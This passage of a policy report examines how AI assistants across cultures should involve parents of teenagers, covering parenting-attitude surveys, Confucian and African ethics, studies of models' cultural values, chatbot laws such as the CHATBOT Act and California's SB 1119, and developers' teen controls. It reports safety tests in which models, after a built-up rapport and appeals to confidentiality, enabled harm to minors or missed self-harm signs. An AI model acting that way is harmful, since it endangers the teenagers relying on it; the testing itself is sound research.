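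In *Culture and Social Change in Mothers' and Fathers' Individualism*, Lansford, Zietz and colleagues (2021) compared parents' attitudes across cultures by interviewing 1,338 families in China, Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. One scale measured authoritarian attitudes, with statements such as "The most important thing to teach children is absolute obedience to their parents". Differences between cultural groups accounted for 35% of the variance in mothers' scores on this scale and 34% in fathers'. They accounted for only 3% of the variance in fathers' collectivism, meaning the importance fathers gave to belonging to a group.

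Even if cultural group explains 35% of the variance in mothers' attitudes, knowing a mother's group would reduce the typical error in guessing her attitudes by only about a fifth. The other 65% of the variance would remain within groups, so the standard deviation within a group would be √0.65, or about 0.81, of the overall standard deviation.

Some of the remaining variation is related to religion and class. In every group for which Lansford and colleagues had income data, parents had more authoritarian attitudes if the mother considered religion important, and less authoritarian attitudes if the mother had more education or the family had more money. The researchers recruited families through schools in particular cities, such as Manila and Medellín, so national samples, which would include rural families, might show even more variation within each country.

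In China, a sample taken only from cities can miss differences between urban and rural families. *Characteristics of Adolescent Life Goals in Contemporary China* found that urban young people were more likely to name goals centred on themselves, while rural ones were more likely to name goals centred on their families or other people. Millions of families have moved between these settings. *Mothers' Experience of Social Change and Individualistic Parenting Goals Over Two Generations* describes urban parents as less controlling and more encouraging of independence, and predicts that families who move to the city will change in that direction. A teenager in Shanghai may have a mother who grew up there and a grandmother who raised her own children in a village. An assistant could not decide which of them to side with by following "Chinese norms".

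### Confucian and communal accounts of the family

Families may have reasons for their norms that averages of people's preferences don't show. The philosopher Ruiping Fan defended family decision-making on Confucian grounds in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). He argued that Western and East Asian medical ethics use the word "autonomy" for two different principles. The Western principle lets each patient decide according to their own idea of a good life. The East Asian principle gives the decision to the family, on the grounds that some things are good for a person regardless of what that person wants, and that harmonious dependence on others is valuable.

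Fan was writing about patients in general, including adults. If a sick 50-year-old man should make decisions together with his family, a 15-year-old girl clearly should too. On this view, an assistant that helps her get contraception without involving her parents isn't neutral between her and them, because it has treated the decision as hers alone.

Confucian texts also give children a duty to object. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether a son who obeys his father's every command is filial. Confucius rejects the idea and says that a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong. Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, wrote that one should follow what is right rather than one's father. These passages count against unconditional obedience, but the duty they describe is to speak to the parent, not to keep a secret. They support having an assistant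 help a teenager express disagreement respectfully.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between reciprocal filial piety, which comes from affection and gratitude, and authoritarian filial piety, which is based on obedience and rank. In *Adolescents' Filial Piety Attitudes in Relation to Their Perceived Parenting Styles*, a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents, those who saw their parents as authoritative later showed more reciprocal filial piety, in both cities and the countryside. Parents who want a devoted child may therefore have good reason to allow some independence.

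African philosophers have had a similar argument. Ubuntu is a southern African term for the idea that people become fully human through their relationships with others. In 1984, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended a strong communal view, holding that people achieve personhood gradually by taking part in a community and meeting its obligations, so a child is not yet a person in the full sense. On this view, a teenager who shuts out parents and elders would cut off the relationships that make growing up possible.

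Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied that Menkiti had exaggerated. Gyekye agreed that people are social by nature, but thought their capacity for moral judgement also lets them question and sometimes reject their community's values. Thaddeus Metz, who has built a moral theory on Ubuntu, defines harmony as sharing a way of life with others and caring about their good. A household that keeps the peace by frightening a child would not be harmonious by that definition.

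A developer that adopted "the Confucian view" or "the African view" would therefore have to choose between Fan and Xunzi, or between Menkiti and Gyekye. All four give the family more weight than Western medical ethics usually does. They would probably all object to an assistant that never mentioned the family, but they don't agree that parents should always make the final decision.

### Does disagreement oblige an outsider to defer?

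One argument would spare the developer from judging between these traditions:

1. Cultures disagree deeply about how much authority parents have over teenagers.
2. No neutral standard can show which culture is right.
3. An outsider should therefore follow the local norm.

Even if no moral standard is neutral, it doesn't follow that outsiders should defer, because that rule isn't neutral either. Missionaries and human rights campaigners from many cultures reject it. Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972) to a view he called "vulgar relativism", which holds that right and wrong are relative to a society but also that every society has a duty of tolerance.

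A more modest defence of following local norms is that a company in California knows little about family life in Kano or Chennai, and its staff won't be there if the advice goes wrong. This is a good reason to follow local custom when suggesting a trusted adult or a way to raise a difficult subject with a grandfather, and when judging what a daughter risks if she is found out. It is a weaker reason to withhold accurate information from her, because a company that doesn't understand her family can't be confident that doing so will serve her better.

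A developer who wants to defer to local norms must still decide whose norm is the local one. If it is the majority's, dissenters are wrong by definition until they become the majority. In 1998, half the country agreed with British parents who valued obedience, and by 2022 about a tenth did. It would be strange if an outsider's duty to those parents' children had reversed because other people changed their minds.

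People may also find their own culture's norms harder to identify than another culture's. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a custom conflicted with someone's preference, such as whether to wait for the host before eating. Participants agreed with one another least when the situation was set in their own country. They may have agreed more about other countries because they simplified foreign customs. If so, developers from outside a culture are likely to oversimplify its norms too.

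The minor's own view is the hardest thing for the argument to accommodate. A 16-year-old in Lagos who doubts the family's faith belongs to Nigerian culture as much as the parents do. Yet the World Values Survey figures come from adults, so a norm based on them leaves out minors' views. A defender could answer that many cultures give elders the right to speak for the young. But the teenager and the parents disagree about how far that very right extends, and Gyekye and Xunzi show that a teenager can object to it without relying on Western ideas.

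### Which countries' values models resemble

Even if a developer doesn't choose a cultural standard, its model will have one, because the model picks up tendencies from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Tao and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), where they asked OpenAI's GPT models ten survey questions in ten different wordings. The questions are the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales of cultural values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* shows that one of the ten is an index built from the child-qualities question. The index contrasts obedience and religious faith with independence and determination.

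Tao and colleagues then measured the distance on the map between each model and 112 countries and territories. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five models they tested were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country in 71–81% of cases.

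Those models are now several generations old. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer ones on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. It compared four cultural cues: writing in a local language, saying that the user comes from the country, asking the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. The scores below show how far each cue moved the model's answers towards those of real respondents. The starting distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 on the same scale, and a negative score means the answers moved away.

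| Model | Local language | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models answered slightly less like local respondents when asked in a local language. Naming the user's country, the cue an assistant is most likely to have, helped only a little. GPT-5.4 did much better at predicting what people in a country would say, but still closed only about a fifth of the gap with local respondents.

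The distance could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave a single answer while the people of a country gave many. If 58% of Nigerians choose obedience and 42% don't, any single answer will differ from the views of at least 42% of them. Better cultural knowledge would make a model's estimate of the average more accurate, but it would not show whether a particular user's parents choose obedience.

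### What models advise in family conflicts

Survey answers may differ from the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, parents oppose a student's wish to leave the degree they chose. In another, a family says that seeing a therapist would bring shame on them. The prompts covered ten countries in several combinations of language and stated nationality, producing 840 replies. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

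Replies to English prompts that named no country averaged 4.23. When English prompts named the user's country, the average was 4.40 for Germany, 3.78 for Nigeria, 3.50 for both China and Japan, and 3.05 for India. The models adapted their advice to the country, but on average it stayed on the individualist side of the scale, even for India. One of the scoring models also rated how strongly each reply stressed personal autonomy, and all three systems averaged above 4.3 on this measure.

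The effect of language differed by model. When the user's country stayed the same, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. A Hindi-speaking teenager could therefore get more collectivist or individualist advice depending on the assistant, for reasons unrelated to their family.

Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in these countries are. That figure is unreliable because the study takes attitudes to obedience from question 31 of the World Values Survey, while the codebook entry in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists obedience as question 17. The advice scores don't depend on this comparison, but the two scoring models agreed only moderately (r = 0.575), and both knew which country the user had named, which may have influenced their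 ratings.

Borah and colleagues tested the conflict between custom and preference more directly by making models choose between them. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference most often, while Mistral almost always followed the custom. Overall, the models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Country affected their choices far more than the age or gender of the people involved. They allowed preferences least often when both people came from the same country, as a teenager and a parent usually do.

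If that pattern extends to minors, a model told to respect culture might support a teenager's privacy in Denver but urge obedience in Delhi, without knowing anything about either family. The researchers caution against treating the models' regional patterns as facts about the countries. The models also did poorly at recognising which situations people disagreed about. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24.

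### Tests with children and teenagers

These studies concern adults, or people whose age has little to do with the dilemma. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested replies to children aged 7 to 11. The researchers told 13 models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, and had another model score how well each reply suited the country. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. But the scoring model used rules the researchers had written for each country, so a high score shows only that a reply fitted those rules.

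The researchers also asked three people from each country to compare pairs of replies. Agreement among the three was 0.62 for China, 0.60 for Pakistan, 0.48 for India and 0.33 for Nigeria, the country on which the models seemed to do best. One Nigerian judge rated the two replies equally good in 64% of the pairs, while another did so in only 4%.

A smaller analysis in the same study, directly relevant to the self-harm case, covered 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter of the replies recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% clearly recommended an adult outside the situation. Advising these children to talk to their parents could lead them to confide in the person who hurts them, even though it may seem like the culturally respectful answer.

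*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test for teenagers' use of AI, built around Chinese schools, families and online platforms. All 13 models gave replies that partly or clearly enabled harm in more than half of the scenarios about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. In ten other conversations, the user built up a relationship with the model before appealing to loyalty or confidentiality. The model that did best overall in the multi-turn tests still failed in six of them. The sample was small and the conversations were synthetic, but the result suggests that a teenager's plea for secrecy can make a model respond less safely to danger.

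This test covers one country, and the four-country test stops at age 11. No published study seems to have compared how models advise teenagers in different countries about their parents. Researchers could give several models the contraception, self-harm and religion cases, change only the country, and ask both teenagers and parents from each place to judge the replies. If only parents judged them, the test would leave out teenagers' views, as the World Values Survey does, and measure only what adults want minors to hear.

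## What chatbot laws and developers now do about parents

Since 2025, legislators and AI developers have written rules on whether a parent must agree before a teenager uses a chatbot, and on what the parent may later learn about that use. Most of these laws treat all families in a country alike, and the developers' rules differ little between countries.

### Whose consent a company needs for a minor's data

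The oldest relevant rules are about data collection. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The parent can then ask to see what the company has collected and tell it to stop collecting more. Congress was thinking of names, addresses and marketing lists, but a chat history tied to an account probably counts too. The parents of an 11-year-old therefore have a reasonable claim under COPPA to read it, until the child turns 13.

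The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets children consent to online services using their data without a parent's approval from age 16, but each member state can lower that age to as low as 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and Sweden 13. The rule applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. Companies can sometimes rely on another ground, such as needing the data to perform a contract. National law then determines whether a 15-year-old can make that contract.

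In India, the age will be 18 from May 2027.

The ages at which minors can consent to data processing have little to do with the law on medical care. In Berlin, a doctor may judge a 15-year-old mature enough to decide about the pill, but a company that relies on consent needs her parent's agreement before it processes her question about the pill. In Stockholm, the same company could accept her own consent.

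### Could an assistant count as a counselling service?

The GDPR partly addresses this problem in Recital 38, part of the explanatory text before its articles. The recital says that a parent's consent "should not be necessary in the context of preventive or counselling services" offered directly to a child. A child who needs help because of a parent would find it hard to ask that parent for permission.

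The exemption is weaker than it looks because it appears only in a recital, not in Article 8, which contains the rule on consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from the text of the law it introduces. Britain avoided this problem by writing the exemption into its own statute in 2018. For the rest of Europe, the best authority for the exemption is guidance the EU's data protection regulators issued in 2020, which gives the example of a child protection service that children reach through online chat.

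A developer could argue that the exemption depends on what a service does. If a 14-year-old describes self-harm and the assistant listens, explains the options and gives a helpline number, it has done much of what a counsellor would do in a text chat. A parental consent rule would deter the same children from using either one.

But the recital refers to services, not individual conversations. A general assistant is offered to everyone for homework, recipes and computer code, and its developer learns that a chat is about self-harm only after starting to process the text. The developer may also want to keep the conversation or train a model on it, which a counselling service would have no reason to do. So a general assistant probably doesn't qualify. A separate counselling product might, if trained staff oversaw it and the company used the data for nothing else. Such a product would also meet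 the conditions in General comment No. 25.

India's rules are clearer about consent. They exempt some organisations from needing a parent's consent, including clinics, mental health establishments, health professionals and schools, but not consumer chatbots. Indian law also restricts companies' monitoring of children's behaviour. The rules allow it for checking that a user is not a child, which should cover age prediction, but it is less clear that a company may scan a minor's messages for signs of self-harm.

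### The CHATBOT Act

The U.S. Congress is considering a much stronger role for parents. The *CHATBOT Act* (S. 4407), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced on 28 April 2026, would require a parent's consent until a user turns 18 and would regulate supervision as well as data.

As introduced, the bill would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" controlled by a parent. If a user aged 13 to 17 tried to open an account, the company would have to notify a parent, get the parent's verifiable consent and offer a family account. If the parent later withdrew consent, the company would have to disable the teenager's account. When the law took effect, companies would also have to close minors' existing accounts that did not meet these conditions.

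A family account would let the parent:

- limit the time the minor spends with the chatbot
- switch off rewards, notifications, purchases and messages the minor did not prompt
- decide how long the chatbot may draw on what the minor has typed
- read "a full record of the conversations and activity", with tools to analyse it
- receive an alert if the minor tries to bypass a control

The company would have to start every setting at its most protective level. If a parent consented but did not want a family account, the company would have to fix the time limits, notifications and similar settings at that level. The bill does not define the most protective time limit. Taken literally, it might be no time at all, which the sponsors can't have meant.

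Under the bill, the parent of a teenager with an ordinary account would have no right to read the teenager's conversations. But a parent who wanted to relax the settings, perhaps to allow an extra hour for homework, would have to create a family account, which would also give them access to the full record of conversations. Many parents might gain this access without seeking it.

The bill sets no age at which the record becomes private, and it has no exception for abuse or for particular subjects. In the religion case, the parents could read every question their 16-year-old had asked about leaving the faith. In the contraception case, a parent could read the conversation even in a state where a clinic would have to keep the same facts confidential. Parents could choose not to read the record, but a teenager could not know whether they had read it.

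The bill applies only to companies whose service provides a chatbot "as its primary function", so it may not cover an assistant inside a social network. It also exempts educational products and narrow tools such as customer service bots. A company's duties would depend on whether it knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the user was a minor. The bill expressly does not require companies to verify ages.

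### Changes in committee

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August 2026, after adopting a substitute text from three of the sponsors and two further amendments. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reproduces remarks in which Cruz, the chair, described new duties for companies. They would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parents of those with family accounts. Cruz said parents would be able to oversee a child's activity, but did not specify whether this still included the full record.

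The bill then went to the full Senate. The House had already passed its own package. In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Liu (2026) called the Senate bills' prospects in the House uncertain.

On the same day, the committee approved a second chatbot bill, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which concerns what a chatbot may remember about a minor. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* reports that the committee's substitute set a default limit of 30 days, which parents could extend. Cruz argued that parents should be free to choose a longer memory because it makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Senator Edward Markey, the bill's author, opposed an amendment to remove the cap and warned of effectively permanent memories of what minors had disclosed, but neither senator proposed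 letting a 17-year-old decide how long a chatbot remembers.

A third bill, the GUARD Act, would instead require chatbots to verify users' ages. The Judiciary Committee reported it to the Senate in May (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### Arguments over the bill

The sponsors' main argument is close to Sue Axon's in the English courts. When they introduced the bill, Cruz said chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", and Schatz cited reports of chatbots that encouraged children to hurt themselves or took the place of friends and family (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*). The sponsors also argue that companies now choose the settings and have commercial reasons to keep children talking. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) adds that parents need tools to understand a child's use "at scale", presumably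 because parents can't read months of chats line by line.

The bill has unusually broad support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters including Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian organisation, and the American Federation of Teachers. It also lists the American Counseling Association, although its members' own work depends on confidentiality.

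The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate. Some parents supervise closely, others set general rules, and many are still deciding, but every company would have to build the same monitoring system for users aged 8, 13 and 17. The sponsors could answer that a family account only gives parents options they can leave unused. Parents could indeed choose not to read the conversations, but a parent who thinks a 17-year-old needs no permission would still have to give consent.

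The post, on the EFF's Deeplinks blog, also warns that the records would attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil disputes. It describes the records as permanent, which may overstate the duty, because the bill as introduced does not say how long companies must keep them. Keeping them for a shorter period would still be risky, since a separated parent might want them for a custody case.

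The EFF's third objection is that the bill extends a children's law to teenagers. Many companies responded to COPPA by barring everyone under 13, because that was easier than getting consent. If the same burden applied up to 18, some companies might bar teenagers too, and their parents would lose the choice the bill was meant to give them.

The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* raises privacy and First Amendment concerns, including about age verification. The bill expressly does not require companies to verify ages, but a company that can be liable for failing to realise a user is 15 has a strong reason to check. The free speech objection resembles the argument that succeeded in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case. The sponsors could reply that the bill regulates accounts and design and does not ban any speech,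 but courts have not yet settled how much that distinction matters.

Some critics of chatbot regulation like the emphasis on parents. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy institute, calls the bill flawed but right to let parents adjust a child's experience. Ambrose would prefer that devices carry an optional signal that the user is a child, which a parent could switch on once and every app could read. Fewer companies would then collect proof of age. The decision would also rest with parents, so a teenager whose parents never set the signal would get no extra protection.

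None of these objections fully addresses the child who is at risk from a parent. That child may be unable to get consent, or may get it from the person they need to talk about. The bill could exempt crisis conversations from the full record, or let a company withhold the record when it reasonably suspects abuse, as HIPAA lets American doctors do, but the version introduced in April does neither.

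### California's duty to alert parents

California has already passed a law requiring parental alerts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists it as Chapter 190 of the state's laws that year.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's chatbot law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and a company that fails to act could be held legally liable. OpenAI supported the law.

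The duty goes well beyond the state's first chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), that law requires operators to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Newsom vetoed a stricter companion bill in 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on minors using chatbots.

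An alert can reach a parent only if the company knows who the parent is, so the new duty gives companies a reason to ask minors for a parent's contact details. The duty also complicates self-harm cases, because a company that faces liability for not alerting a parent but little penalty for a needless alert will tend to send more alerts, including to parents who are causing the distress.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 1119 would have required operators to prevent chatbots from "providing health advice" to children, among other things. Read broadly, this would have stopped an assistant from explaining the pill to a 15-year-old who could lawfully go to a California clinic alone and ask for it. The same version would also have let parents set preferences and time limits, and disable access for children under 16.

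California is one of many states drafting such rules. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. The CHATBOT Act would override only those that conflict with it.

### China, Australia and Italy

Chinese law requires a guardian's consent before a company processes the personal information of a child under 14. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could receive risk alerts, block particular characters, limit the child's time and see a summary of how the child used the service. If a user spoke of suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

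A summary fits the Chinese rule against reading a minor's private messages better than a transcript would, and it gives parents less than the CHATBOT Act's full record. On this point, China does not seek more parental access than the United States, contrary to what a developer might assume.

Australia focuses on what chatbots say to children. Its online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. The codes require companies to prevent certain AI chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or discussing suicide and self-harm with them in harmful ways. They rely more on checking users' ages than on involving parents. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, generally does not cover stand-alone assistants.

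Under Australian guidance on data, organisations should assess whether a young person can understand what they are agreeing to, which is close to the English approach to medical treatment. If an individual assessment isn't practical, they may presume that anyone aged 15 or over can consent. Australia's Parliament set a deadline of 10 December 2026 for a children's online privacy code, which may change the details.

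Italy has the most direct rule. A September 2025 law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. From 14, minors may consent to the use of their own data if the company explains it in terms they can understand. The CHATBOT Act would instead require a parent to decide for an American 15-year-old.

### OpenAI's design, step by step

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described its rules for teenagers in more detail than most of its competitors have. It has developed these rules in stages since September 2025.

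To decide who is a teenager, OpenAI asks users their age and also predicts it from signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day it is active. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes automatically into a separate teenage version of the product. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) states that when the company is unsure, it treats the user as under 18 and lets adults prove their age. An adult mistaken for a minor loses some freedom until then, while a minor mistaken for an adult goes without the protections, including possible alerts to parents.

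The model then follows the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added in December 2025 to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The four commitments in these principles are to put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. The model should also take extra care over self-harm, sexual content, drugs, eating disorders and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior".

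That last phrase fits the self-harm case well. It fits the contraception case less clearly, because using contraception is not unsafe, though a relationship with a much older partner would be. It does not seem to apply to a 16-year-old who wants to read about leaving a religion. Under the principles, the assistant would mostly suggest talking to a trusted adult (step 2 on the scale of parental involvement) and sometimes urge the teenager to tell a parent (step 3).

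Parents are directly involved only if their account is linked to their teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent can then set quiet hours, adjust how sensitive content is handled and turn off some features, but cannot read the conversations. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent, which may start an argument in a strict household.

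OpenAI also sends safety alerts to parents with linked accounts in what it calls limited high-risk situations. Software flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm, and trained staff review it before the company contacts the parent. The alert contains only the information the parent needs in order to help. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans a teenager's linked account over violence.

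ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced on 18 August 2026, combined these protections and added others. Parents can now get alerts about eating disorders. They or their teenagers can set study hours, when ChatGPT guides the teenager through a problem instead of giving the answer. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules also matter for parental authority, because a teenager is less likely to treat a chatbot as a substitute parent if it does not act like one.

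### Safety before privacy

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". For adults, he wanted conversations with AI to be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

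Child helplines do roughly the opposite, since they mainly alert emergency or child protection services. OpenAI's parents-first order will work better in most families, because a parent can reach the teenager within a minute, but it will work worst where the teenager most needs help from someone other than a parent. The company's later descriptions also limit alerts to parents with linked accounts, which is narrower than what Altman promised.

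The research on clinics suggests that privacy can keep some teenagers safe, although Altman presents safety and privacy as competing values. In such cases, deciding whether to send an alert requires an estimate of how many teenagers it would save and how many it would discourage from speaking openly. Ranking the two values can't replace that estimate.

The people who shaped these rules are mostly experts in health and child development. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wanted young people's use of AI to be thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults, which seems to call for more supervision than an optional link provides. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, set up in October 2025, advised on parental controls and how to notify parents. Six of its eight original members came from American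 institutions. A larger network of doctors and psychologists with experience in about 60 countries advised on how the model should respond to distress.

These experts are well qualified to say what tends to harm a 15-year-old, but less qualified to say how much a family in Chennai or Kano is entitled to know, because that is partly a moral question. OpenAI applies the same principles to everyone from 13 to 17, and does not adjust them for a family's country or, at least explicitly, for age within that range.

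### Google, Meta, Character.AI and Anthropic

Google lets children under 13 use its Gemini assistant through Family Link, its system for supervised accounts. It announced in 2025 that parents would get a notice when their child first used Gemini and could turn Gemini off. The age at which a young person can manage a Google account alone follows data law, so it is 13 in the United States, 15 in France and 16 in Germany. Until recently, a supervised child could end the supervision at that age without a parent's approval. After criticism from parents in January 2026, Google said it would require that approval. Its rule is now stricter than OpenAI's, under which a teenager can end the supervision but the parent is told.

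Meta, which owns Instagram, offers both a general assistant and AI characters. In October 2025 it announced that parents who supervise a teenager's account would be able to block the characters and see which topics the teenager discussed with Meta's AI, but not the conversations. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built the new controls. A list of topics is less intrusive than a transcript, but an entry such as "religion" or "sexual health" may be enough to reveal the one fact a teenager wants to hide.

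Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. It had faced lawsuits from families, including one over a 14-year-old's death. It had earlier introduced a weekly email that told parents how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what was said in the chats.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, requires users of its own app to be at least 18. It looks for signs that a user is younger and closes the accounts of minors it identifies. Other businesses may build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards and follow children's privacy law. A 15-year-old may therefore still talk to Claude through a homework app, and the company that runs the app would decide what parents can see.

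Under an adults-only rule, such as the one for Claude's own app, a parent cannot give a 16-year-old permission to use the assistant. This differs from step 4 on the scale, where the assistant refuses to help without a parent. The company avoids having to choose between a teenager and the parents, but neither has a say. The rule also doesn't specify what the assistant should do when a minor is using it anyway.

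| Service | What parents must or may decide | What parents can learn | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ages 13–17 | May link accounts and change settings | Alerts about serious danger | Steps 2–3, and step 5 if linked |
| Gemini, under 13 | Supervise the account and may switch Gemini off | That the child has started using it | Close to step 4 |
| Meta's AI, teenagers | May supervise and block characters | Topics of conversation | Between steps 5 and 6 |
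| Character.AI, under 18 | Cannot permit open-ended chat | Under the earlier design, time spent and characters used | Outside the scale |
| Claude's own app, under 18 | Cannot permit an account | Nothing | Outside the scale |

The family accounts in the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would combine steps 4 and 6. No major developer's standard design gave parents full transcripts of a teenager's conversations.

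The differences between countries are mostly legal and practical. Minimum ages follow local data law, ChatGPT gives local helpline numbers, and Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some countries. Companies also introduce features in a few countries first. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert supervising parents to repeated searches about suicide, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. None of these differences reflects what families in a country think parents should know.

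### Do the controls work?

Independent testers have examined a few parts of these systems. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI introduced parental controls, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried them with test accounts. After a conversation that suggested a risk of self-harm, the alert took about a day to reach the parent's account, a delay that could make it useless in an emergency. This was one journalist's test of a new product, and OpenAI has since changed the system.

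The next month, a mental health laboratory at Stanford and Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, published a broader test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers posed as teenagers with conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The chatbots often responded properly to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm, but in longer, more realistic conversations they missed warning signs spread over many messages. The testers concluded that teenagers should not rely on the chatbots for mental health support. A system that misses these signs also cannot alert a parent to them.

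Testers need to specify which layer of a product they are examining, as an earlier study from August 2025 shows. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent ChatGPT's underlying model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. The group used the connection meant for software developers, so the results show what the model would do without the protections in the teenage version of the app. OpenAI now publishes results from its own under-18 safety tests, which are broader but not independent.

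Optional controls also don't help families that never turn them on. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, by the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled. Parents who link accounts are probably more involved already, so the families that use the controls may not be the ones that need them most. The CHATBOT Act would address low uptake by making consent compulsory, and it would have government auditors report how many parents chose family accounts.

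Research on older monitoring software gives some reason for caution. In 2018, Arup Ghosh, Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of American parents and teenagers and found that teenagers whose parents used control apps reported more online risks than other teenagers. The survey does not show that the apps made things worse, because parents may have installed them after their children ran into trouble. In a companion study of 736 children's reviews of such apps, 79% gave two stars or fewer, often because the apps felt invasive or damaged the children's relationship with their parents, though children who write reviews are probably angrier than most. Some reviewers praised apps that helped them manage their own time, which is closer to OpenAI's study hours than to a full transcript.

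These tests measure whether a control works, whether families use it and whether children like it, but not whether a parent who received an alert helped, did nothing or punished the child. No published trial seems to have followed families after an AI safety alert, though the companies that send these alerts could ask both the parent and the teenager a few weeks later.

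## Six possible defaults, tested on the same cases

A developer that serves every country has at least six ways to decide how far its assistant involves parents:

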